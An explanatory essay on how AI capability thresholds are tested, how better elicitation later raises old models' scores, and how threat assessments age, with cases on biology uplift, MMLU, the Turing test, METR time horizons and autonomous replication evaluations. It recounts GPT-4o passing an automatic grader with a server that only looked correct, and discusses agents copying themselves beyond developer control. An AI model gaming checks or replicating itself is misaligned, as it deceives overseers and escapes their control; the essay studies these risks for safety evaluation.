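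The most explicit requirement about elicitation is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the July 2025 text, signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods to keep the risk of under-elicitation low, and must match what realistic misusers could achieve. A plain prompt like the one M received in March would not be enough. But developers define their own risk levels under the code, so it governs how thoroughly they must test for capabilities more than what counts as crossing a level. Anthropic lists the code among the rules its compliance framework covers.

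### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the higher biology threshold

Anthropic has judged each of its recent models to be below the threshold for novel weapons, sometimes by an uncomfortably narrow margin. In June 2026 it called its judgment of Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if the model had no safeguards. Although it judged the model to be below the threshold, Anthropic widened the biological safeguards and kept them for later models. In September it found that Claude Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1.

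In November the company reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results of an exercise in which teams used the model on scientific problems for 16 hours. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2.

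But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and running analyses but a poor judge of which technical details mattered. This supports the view that the level was not crossed, because scarce specialists are valuable largely for that kind of judgment.

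The exercise measured what these teams got from the model in two days. The teams also reported serious problems with the software around it, which Anthropic did not necessarily attribute to the model's abilities. Better software might have raised the scores, as it did for M in September.

*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside reading of the previous model's tests, finds a similar weakness. It agrees that Mythos 5.1 was probably below the threshold. But it notes that in an RNA sequence design task, Anthropic gave the model one million tokens, worth about $50, while people had two to three hours of time that the review values at $150 to $250 an hour. Overall, it estimates that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. It also objects that the verdict rested mostly on a small number of human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and that no outside group had checked the verdict.

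Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict on Mythos 5.2 too, and thought such a modest improvement was unlikely to have put the model over the threshold. But he wanted Anthropic to explain what score would have. He also expects that someone will eventually find a way around the ways these models fail, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". His worry is about elicitation. If a better scaffold or a different way of working with the model can supply the missing judgment, a test of ordinary teams will show steady, modest gains until somebody finds the method.

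*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes a partial remedy. Developers would keep the final thresholds and add earlier levels based on measurements such as how long a task takes with the model or how much correction people have to supply. For example, a developer could commit in advance to tighter safeguards if graders estimated that the model saved more than 20 working days. Mowshowitz would then know which number mattered, and the developer couldn't choose it after seeing the results. The proposal gives no specific numbers, and a model whose capabilities jumped suddenly could still pass several levels between one test and the next.

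## Dating a crossing after the fact

When a new method takes an old model past a capability level, the crossing has three possible dates: when a model with the ability first existed, when someone first showed the ability, and when people agreed that a model had passed the level.

Model M's weights were finished by March, so by then they could have scored 60 with the right scaffold. Somebody showed this in September. Suppose an outside group reruns the test in November on new tasks and gets about the same score, and M's developer accepts the result. The dates for the threshold of 50 are then March, September and November. The latent standard goes by the first of these and the demonstrated standard by the second. (For GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning, the dates were roughly May 2020, July 2020 and 2022.)

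M had the ability itself by March at the latest. If the developer saved copies of M during training, it can test those with the September scaffold too. Suppose the January copy scores 40 and the February copy 55. With that scaffold, M crossed the threshold between January and February. A better scaffold might take the January copy past 50 as well, so better elicitation can move this date earlier but never later.

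The date of the first demonstration is easier to find, though it depends on whether a hobbyist's post counts. Agreement that the level was crossed rarely has a single date, because developers, outside testers and governments accept it at different times, and some may never accept it.

### The human-expert score on MMLU

MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, including law, history and medicine. Its creators estimated that human experts would score 89.8%. On December 6, 2023, the heads of Google and Google DeepMind announced in *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) that Gemini Ultra was the first model to beat that score.

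Gemini Ultra reached the level only with a special method. *Gemini* (2023) reports a score of 83.7% with five solved examples in the prompt, which was lower than GPT-4's. Google then had the model write 32 chains of thought for each question. If enough of them agreed on an answer, Google counted that answer. Otherwise, it counted the answer the model gave without any reasoning. Google used separate questions to decide how much agreement was enough.

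Microsoft got a slightly higher score from GPT-4 within a week, judging by a December 12 post about it that DailyAI quotes. The work took a couple of days, according to Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier*. Its method, Medprompt, uses no fine-tuning. It picks the most effective worked examples while the test is running and combines the results of several calls to the model, according to Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models*. An extended version added simpler prompts and used GPT-4's confidence in each answer to choose between them.

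| Method | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples | 86.4% | 83.7% |
| Google's method, 32 chains of thought | 87.29% | 90.04% |
| Medprompt, 5 calls | 89.1% | not reported |
| Medprompt, 20 calls | 89.56% | not reported |
| Extended Medprompt | 90.10% | not reported |

Each company's method raised its own model's score the most. Google's method added 6.3 points to Gemini Ultra's score and less than one point to GPT-4's, so Google's comparison made GPT-4 look further from the expert score than it was.

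Microsoft used a version of GPT-4 labeled 1106, for November 6, 2023, so a model that could reach the expert score with good prompting existed about a month before Google's announcement. The date can't safely be moved back to GPT-4's release in March 2023, because the two versions were probably different models. On HumanEval, a programming test, OpenAI had reported 67.0% for the earlier GPT-4, and Microsoft got 87.8% from the November version, both with prompts that contained no examples. Differences in prompt wording might explain some of that 21-point gap, but changes to the weights probably explain much of it.

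The case doesn't show that GPT-4 got there first, either. Gemini Ultra's weights must also have existed for some time before December 6.

Gemini Ultra beat the expert score by only 0.24 points and GPT-4 by 0.30. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so a score near 90% has a margin of error of about half a point, and the expert score is itself an estimate. Outsiders also couldn't fully reproduce Microsoft's best GPT-4 result, because it relied on confidence scores that OpenAI didn't yet offer to the public. The evidence is enough to say that by the end of 2023 two models were about level with the estimated expert score when they could make many attempts at each question, but not which model was first or in which month.

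### A persona for the Turing test

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen ran it in 2025 with nearly 500 participants and five-minute conversations, and a separate replication used 15-minute conversations. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports how often interrogators took each program for the human. An interrogator who can't tell the difference will pick the machine half the time.

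| Program | With a persona prompt | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | not applicable | 23% |

The persona prompt instructed GPT-4.5 to play a specific character with its own way of writing. The prompt contained no replies to copy, and the weights were the same with and without it, so the model had an elicitation gap of at least 37 points.

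The 73% result supports a date only for GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt, which could have passed from the model's release in February 2025. Llama 3.1 moves the date back to July 2024, when Meta published it, because interrogators did no better than chance at telling it from a person. For at least seven months, anyone with the hardware could have run a model that passes this test, but nobody had shown that it could.

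Without the persona prompt, neither model passed. Bergen's explanation is that the models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". If the level includes working that out, the study gives no crossing date, because people did that part. For someone worried about fraud, the earlier date is the relevant one, since a fraudster can also write a persona prompt, which Jones thinks is relatively easy.

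GPT-4o's low score is weak evidence of what it could have done. It did about as well as ELIZA without a persona, but GPT-4.5's score doubled with one. The evidence about GPT-4 is better, because Jones and Bergen had earlier tested it with many prompts. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that, with the best prompt, people took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of conversations, compared with 66% for real humans, which suggests it fell short. But interrogators in that test talked to one partner at a time, so its percentages aren't comparable with those in the table.

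The date also depends on the language. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model passed a two-respondent test in Finnish, run in May 2026 with a pool of 66 volunteers. This shows that a model could pass in Finnish by then, but it doesn't show when one first could.

### Estimates that go down

New elicitation only raises estimates of an old model's capabilities, but correcting a measurement can raise or lower them. METR's time horizon estimates have moved in both directions.

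A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR fits a curve to the model's results,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

On January 29, 2026, METR released version 1.1 of these estimates. It added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, then the top model, rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, and that the doubling time of the trend since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. This raised the yearly growth from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold.

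These figures imply that the estimates for some older models fell. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and Opus 4.5's in November 2025, a doubling time of 165 days gives about six doublings, and one of 131 days gives seven and a half. If the estimates at the end of the trend rose only slightly, those at the start must have fallen, probably by a factor of two or three.

The revision also changes when one would expect a model to pass a given level. The expected date for passing a horizon of eight hours, a full working day, was 121 days after the release of Opus 4.5 under the old figures and is 77 days after it under the new ones.

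In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake. Its method had included a penalty that made the fitted curves too shallow, which lengthened the estimated horizons of strong models. For example, if a model succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks, a curve with slope β = 1 falls to 50% at 8 hours, but one with β = 0.8 doesn't reach 50% until 11.3 hours. Removing the penalty cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, although the models hadn't changed and METR hadn't rerun any tasks.

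Whether Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026 depends on how METR analyzes the results:

| Tasks and method | Time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted | 5 h 20 min |

METR's official figure is the first. METR warns that the adjustment is very uncertain, and it attributes the low figure for private tasks mostly to a few public research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR found no sign of memorization in simple checks.

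The statistical uncertainty is even wider. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.5, under the earlier version, METR gave an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The first model past eight hours was therefore most likely Opus 4.6, but it could have been Opus 4.5 three months earlier or a model released after both.

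### Conditions for a sound backdated claim

Someone who says that an old model had already reached a level should be able to show six things.

1. The weights are the ones from the earlier date. "GPT-4" names several models. A dated snapshot names one, and OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* describes snapshots as a way to lock in a specific version.
2. The method adds no answers. A persona prompt describes how to talk, which is fair. A scaffold containing hints written for the test's own tasks would not be.
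3. The test items didn't leak into the training data. Google found that a hundred extra training steps on web pages linked to HellaSwag, a common-sense test, took Gemini Ultra to 96.0%. Its reported score without them was 87.8%, with a different number of examples in the prompt.
4. The result holds on fresh problems, written after the model's training and after the method was final. In Google's tests, Gemini Ultra led GPT-4 by 7.4 points on HumanEval, which was public, but by only 1.0 on a new set of programming problems that had never been on the web.
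5. The human baseline is the same. METR combines several people's times on a task with the geometric mean. The ordinary average would make its tasks about 25% longer, and every model's horizon would grow with them.
6. The testers report their failed attempts. If they try 20 useless scaffolds, and each has a 5% chance of clearing the threshold by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

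The Turing test result does well on most of these. OpenAI listed only one snapshot of GPT-4.5, interrogators made up their own questions, and the human baseline was a person in the same test. The MMLU result is weaker because the questions had been public for years and the baseline was an estimate. Microsoft did publish the two lower scores it got on the way to 90.10%, which is not a full count of attempts but is more than most claims of this kind include.

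For Model M, the September result meets only the first condition for certain. The outside group's rerun in November supplies the fresh problems. The group should also record how many scaffolds people tried before one worked, because users in March would probably have been more likely to find a scaffold that took two attempts than one that took two hundred.

### Models nobody can test again

All of this requires access to the old model, which can end within months. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that GPT-4.5 was withdrawn from the company's developer service on July 14, 2025, four and a half months after release. OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-4 in March 2026. The November version that Microsoft used is listed under both March and October 2026, so it is gone whichever date is right. OpenAI was due to withdraw gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the model that played chess, in September 2026, and is due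 to withdraw GPT-5 and o3 on December 11.

Outsiders therefore can't test whether the original GPT-4 would have reached 89.8% with Microsoft's method, or run GPT-4.5 with a better persona. They can still reanalyze saved results, as METR did in March, to correct estimates of how a model performed under the old elicitation, but this can't reveal an ability that nobody had elicited before the model became unavailable.

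Fine-tuning may become impossible even sooner. OpenAI closed its public fine-tuning service to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 2027. After that, outsiders will have only prompts and scaffolds for OpenAI's hosted models, although fine-tuning on a few good examples can reveal abilities that prompts miss.

A developer that withdraws a model from sale can keep the weights and run any test it likes later. OpenAI may also still provide dedicated capacity to some customers after a shutdown date. But when only the developer has access, no one else can check a claim about its past models, and the developer may not welcome the answer. If the weights are published, anyone can run new tests, such as giving Llama 3.1 another persona in 2030. The known history of crossings will therefore probably be more complete for open models than for the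 hosted models that were ahead of them.

Developers have good reasons to retire old models, which cost money to run and have few users. But a developer could meet most of the need for access to them by keeping the weights and letting outside testers run them on request. This would also allow the yearly retests that could show whether the elicitation gap is shrinking.

### Whether an alarm will mark the moment

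People may not agree that AI has passed a level until long afterward, even with good tests and full access. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the research institute MIRI argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that we should expect this with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

Yudkowsky starts from a psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while students in a group mostly sat still, each watching the others stay calm. In Yudkowsky's reading, the students in groups had enough evidence to act but were afraid of looking foolish.

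A fire alarm solves this problem, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. According to the essay, as quoted in *What's a fire alarm for?*, people learn from the alarm that "it's socially okay to react to the fire". Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has. With an alarm, the date of agreement comes immediately after the date of demonstration.

Yudkowsky argued that no event will give people a signal about AGI that nobody will be embarrassed to act on. Important technologies have often seemed decades away, even to scientists in the field, five years before they arrived, and each advance can be explained away as narrow. People who wait for such a signal will therefore wait too long. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his essay's prediction for the average case: "not act at all until after it's essentially over".

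The record since then fits the part about agreement fairly well. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* points out that people had proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs that AGI was near. AI has reached all of these, and most people didn't take any of them as the signal. Bergen responded to the Turing test result by saying that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" instead of intelligence. That may well be correct, but it also shows how a milestone can lose its meaning once a model reaches it.

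Measurements can also become unreliable when people most need them. On January 14, 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March 5, Cotra considered that prediction much too low and guessed more than 100 hours, but doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to check. In May, METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

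One objection is that Yudkowsky picked cases where experts expected a technology to arrive later than it did. A reader of the essay replied in 2017 that AI had the opposite problem, having been "ten years away" for longer than the reader had been alive. The criticism of his historical argument is fair, since early predictions of AI failed for decades. But forecasts that err in both directions make it harder to agree on an alarm, because each false prediction makes the next person who speaks up look more foolish.

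The AI researcher Oren Etzioni suggested that certain achievements could serve as canaries in a coal mine, and that their arrival would leave time to prepare. *New article from Oren Etzioni* replies that this works only if there is ample time between those achievements and AGI, which many experts doubt. People would also have to agree beforehand on which achievements count as canaries and keep to that agreement afterward.

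Capability thresholds are an attempt to arrange that. No major developer had such a policy in 2017, and several do now. These policies have led developers to act without agreement, as when Anthropic and OpenAI took precautions over Opus 4 and Astra. So Yudkowsky seems to have been right that no shared signal would come, but too pessimistic in expecting nobody to act before one did. Both companies, though, were taking precautions with their own models, under rules they had written themselves. The lack of a shared signal still matters for getting rivals and governments to move together.

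## What later discoveries do to earlier threat assessments

Companies' own rules depend on threat assessments, and people keep relying on an assessment long after its date. Someone who reads in December that Model M has not reached its threshold may not notice that the developer tested it in March, with only one plain prompt.

An assessment is a definite claim only if it names the version of the model, the elicitation, the budget and the date. Depending on how much work it had done, M's developer could have made any of these claims in March:

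| Claim made in March | After the September scaffold |
|---|---|
| M scored 30 with a plain prompt and one attempt per task. | True, and will stay true |
| We spent $10,000 on prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning, and M never scored above 34. | True, but now a poor reason to think M can't reach 50 |
| We don't expect anyone to get M to 50 before our next test. | A forecast that failed |
| M can't score 50. | False when the developer wrote it |

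The last verdict assumes that the scaffold elicited an ability the model already had rather than supplying it. The bottom claim is the shortest and easiest to repeat, but it needs by far the most evidence.

### Why findings of inability expire

For a model with fixed weights and a fixed budget, the best score anyone has found can rise but not fall. The claim that the model can score 60 stays true as long as somebody has the weights and the scaffold, but the claim that nobody knows how to get it to 50 is true only until somebody works out how.

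If there were a 5% chance each month that someone would find a method that takes M past its threshold, the March verdict would have a 74% chance of still holding after six months, 54% after a year and 29% after two years. The real rate would vary. It is probably highest soon after release, when many people are trying the model, and it jumps when someone publishes a general technique, such as chain of thought, that works on old models too. Falling token prices also increase what an attacker could do for $50, even if nobody invents a new method.

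A finding that a model can do a task holds only if the model really did it. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a test of whether GPT-4o could set up a copy of an open-source language model on a rented server. A few attempts passed the automatic grader, but people who read the records found that GPT-4o had failed. In one case, it had started a web server that looked right from the outside but never produced text from a model.

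When a later result contradicts an assessment, it helps to ask whether the testers could have used the new method at the time. If the September scaffold relied only on techniques that were public in March, M's developer tested M badly by the standards of March. If the scaffold needed an idea first published in August, the developer wasn't at fault for leaving it out, but the claim "M can't score 50" was still too strong.

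Anthropic's omissions before October 2024 were avoidable, since best-of-N sampling and step-by-step reasoning were already well known. An Anthropic employee, commenting on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, conceded "significant under-elicitation" but wrote that the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. If that is right, the scores were too low but the verdicts were still correct. In M's case, the score of 30 was accurate, but the conclusion that M couldn't reach 50 was wrong.

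### Whether GPT-4 could copy itself

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) reports one of the best-known negative findings about a dangerous ability. It tested whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles. An agent that could do all this might spread beyond its developer's control. The researchers gave tools and 12 tasks to four simple agents built from GPT-4 and other models of the time. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on the others.

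The team expected that fine-tuning the same models could produce much better agents, even if the training had nothing to do with replication. It also wrote that, unless developers ran further tests during pre-training, the existing tests gave no good assurance about the next generation of models, such as ones with 100 times the effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms).

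The record of what those four agents did is as reliable in December 2026 as it was in 2023. No one established the stronger claim that GPT-4 couldn't replicate under any elicitation, but some later evidence supports it. METR's further work on GPT-4 didn't clearly improve its performance on general tasks. GPT-4o, a later model, scored 0% on OpenAI's replication tasks in 100 trials. It could usually complete single steps, such as logging in to a remote machine, but couldn't combine them to finish a task.

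Even 100 failures can be weaker evidence than they seem. If OpenAI spread the trials evenly over ten tasks, each task got ten trials, and ten failures show only that the success rate on that task was probably below 26%. GPT-4o also had different weights from GPT-4, so its failures are indirect evidence about GPT-4.

Outsiders can't settle the question by retesting the original GPT-4, because OpenAI withdrew it in March 2026. The withdrawal also makes the answer less urgent, since a withdrawn model is dangerous only if someone has stolen a copy.

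The 2023 result offers no reassurance about current models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) treated the ability to do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks as a checkpoint on the way to more worrying abilities, such as autonomous replication. By March 2026, METR's official estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours. That estimate doesn't show that Opus 4.6 could replicate, and it is based on a 50% success rate, which is a fairly low standard. But it puts recent models well outside the range that the 2023 tests covered, so the only way to know whether they can replicate is to test them.

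### Novices in a biology laboratory

Tests of how much a model helps people are harder to interpret, because the people do the eliciting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on biology tasks for eight weeks. The tasks modeled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions.

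The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use as a tool. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%).

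Only four of the 77 people with AI succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, and experts and practiced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The trial result means the true rate for such people with AI was very probably below 13%, which is strong evidence against both the 40.4% and 27% figures.

The trial is much weaker evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people in either group finished. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success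 on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit fits these numbers best, and a tripling is unlikely.

Participants may also have failed to elicit all the help the models could give. They had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences, a mistake that is hard for a novice to notice. Yet people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have helped. Hong and colleagues think more skilled novices might have got more help from the same models. They warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, or what people could do with extra software built around the models.

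The type of task also matters. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The model can do much of the work itself in such tasks, but someone still has to keep the cells alive in a laboratory. Participants in both groups of the 2025 laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

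The trial therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that eight weeks with the chatbots of mid-2025 didn't enable large numbers of novices to complete this work. The results were already becoming outdated when they came out, 180 days after the last session. Hong and colleagues mention a newer biology system, Biomni Lab, that makes far fewer errors in analyzing sequences. The finding about hands-on skill may last longer, since a better model still can't do the physical lab work. But the trial can't refute Anthropic's judgment in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background, because that judgment concerned a later model. Checking it in the same way would take another eight weeks and another 150 people.

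### Testing again

The obvious way to update an old result is to test again. Anthropic's original 2023 policy required a new test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools, according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. In October 2024 the company extended the three-month interval to six months. Version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, still called for a full assessment once six months of new elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic said it used months because it had no good way to measure the improvements themselves.

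The computing trigger suits a developer training ever larger models. A hundredfold increase in computing contains three fourfold jumps, so the trigger would have prompted the kind of intermediate tests that Kinniment and Sato's team asked for. It would not prompt new tests of M, because M's weights never change.

A calendar trigger covers M only if the testers bring new methods. If the developer had repeated its plain prompt in June, M would have scored 30 again. Even then, if people discover methods at random times and testers check every six months, a dangerous method will circulate for three months on average before the next test. Checking every three months cuts that to six weeks but doubles the work.

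Anthropic's current policy has neither trigger. Under Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly available models. It adds an analysis between reports when it releases a significantly more capable model, or finds that one it uses internally poses significantly greater risks. A new scaffold for an old model doesn't trigger an analysis before the next report. That report must include evaluations of each model it covers, but they don't have to be new.

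The change has some merit, because a Risk Report has to weigh what models can do against the safeguards in place, and that matters more to the public than a score. The research group GovAI notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic didn't weaken any of its existing safeguards. But it points out that the company dropped its commitment to pause, though Anthropic still promises delays in some situations that depend on its competitors. Under the 2025 policy, if a model turned out to need protections that Anthropic couldn't provide even temporarily, the company would replace the model with a weaker one or, if it couldn't secure the weights, delete them. A retest is worth more when the developer has said beforehand what it will do about a bad result.

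Under the EU's Code of Practice, as published in July 2025, a signatory must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. The code's examples of what could undermine that case include new tools, a larger inference budget and better evaluation methods. Signatories must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months.

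M's September scaffold would fairly clearly trigger this duty, but the developer would have to learn about the scaffold and accept that the change was material. Updating a report also doesn't restrict a model.

### How long a buffer lasts

To estimate how long M's 20-point safety buffer should have lasted, suppose that a tenfold increase in training computing adds 10 points on its benchmark. By the compute-equivalent measure described earlier, the buffer was worth

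10^(20/10) = 100,

or a hundredfold increase in training computing. If new techniques improve a model each year by as much as five times the computing would, the buffer should last

log 100 / log 5 ≈ 2.9 years.

Nobody knows the yearly rate well. The buffer would last two years at the tenfold rate that Lifland and colleagues tentatively estimated, and about 15 months at fortyfold, the top of the range they considered. All of these periods are comfortably long for a developer that retests every six months. At fivefold a year, six months of progress should add only about 3.5 points.

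One scaffold used up the whole buffer in six months and added another 10 points. By the same measure, it was equivalent to a thousandfold increase in computing.

The average is misleading here because progress on a single model comes in jumps. A fivefold yearly rate could mean hundreds of small improvements or one enormous one every few years, and a buffer has to cover the largest jump before the next test. Worked examples raised the original GPT-3's score on MultiArith by 36 points. A buffer that size would have required M's developer to treat any model scoring above 14 as if it had reached 50, which would cause many false alarms.

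Part of M's buffer may never have existed. If a week's work on ordinary scaffolds in March would have raised the score to 45, the true distance to the threshold was at most 5 points, and the other 15 came from poor testing. Better elicitation at the start is therefore the easiest way to improve a buffer. The developer can then reserve the margin for methods that nobody has invented yet.

Anthropic's 2025 policy tried to account for later improvements in a model's capabilities. Testers had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". They also left headroom in case someone stole or fine-tuned the model in the following months, and informally forecast how much its results would improve before the next test. Anthropic admitted that such effects were very difficult to estimate. The exception for surprising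 advances is understandable, since no developer can plan for every one, but it excludes the kind of event that took M past its threshold.

### Watching what users do

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can look for methods its testers missed. When people began using the September scaffold, M's developer would have seen long chains of requests unlike anything in its own tests, and could have copied the method and rerun the benchmark that week. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to state in advance what evidence would show that the risks from models under its stricter protections were still acceptable, and to review that evidence regularly.

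Monitoring usage logs is the only remedy that draws on the ingenuity of millions of users. But it works only after someone has found the method, and that person may be the one the developer is worried about. The logs also contain only text, so the developer can see that a user asked about growing cells but not whether the cells lived. If someone steals the model and runs it elsewhere, the developer's logs won't record that use.

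### Before publishing the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't watch how people use them, so it has to do most of its threat assessment before release. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them using reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag puzzles in a programming environment.

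The fine-tuned models still scored below OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below the level it calls High in both areas. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisers agreed that the larger gpt-oss model had not reached High, even after training with the company's best methods. On most biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to publish.

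This negative finding is much stronger than M's because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods, and the team tried to get the highest score it could. The team also went beyond testing the version trained to refuse harmful requests, since anyone can retrain the model.

The finding dates from August 2025, but attackers have no deadline and can combine fine-tuning with scaffolds and inference budgets that came later. Any mistake in OpenAI's assessment of o3 also carries over to the comparison with o3. If better elicitation would have taken o3 to High, then scoring below o3 is weaker evidence that a model is below High.

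By contrast, the claim that releasing gpt-oss made little difference grows stronger when better open models come out, because gpt-oss then adds less to what an attacker could already get. That isn't reassuring if the reason is that all open models have become more dangerous.

Most of the other remedies depend on keeping control of the weights. In a footnote to the 2025 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that a model with published weights might be unable to pass its tests for resistance to misuse, because fine-tuning removes safeguards so easily. If M's developer had published the weights in March, it could still have retested M in September and announced the score of 60, but it could not have closed accounts, added filters or withdrawn the model. The announcement would mainly have helped defenders, who could repair vulnerable software or tighten checks on laboratory orders, though attackers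 would also have learned from it that the scaffold worked.

The buffer for a model on a private server has to last until the next test, but a published model needs one that lasts as long as the model is good enough to be worth misusing, which could be many years. At the average rate used above, even M's hundredfold buffer would run out in about three years.

### When the tests stop working

All these remedies require tests that can distinguish models below a threshold from models above it, and such tests are getting scarcer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) warned that as models complete more of METR's tasks, its estimates depend more on choices in the analysis. Few tasks are long enough to challenge the best models, and Cotra adds that the time humans need for long tasks is more often guessed than measured.

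A wide uncertainty interval can make it impossible to measure the buffer between a model's capability and a threshold. METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A threshold of 40 hours would have been more than three times the estimate but still well inside the interval, so METR could not have said whether the model had any buffer left.

By November, the abilities most relevant to automating AI research were still improving fast and getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Megan Kinniment was also first author on the 2023 replication tests. METR's update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology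 Review reporting.

The models did worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They may lack the ability, or nobody may have found how to elicit it, as with other work that software can't easily check. Both findings of inability date from November 2026, so anyone who cites them a year later should first find out which models METR used, what tools and budget the models had, and whether anyone has tried again.
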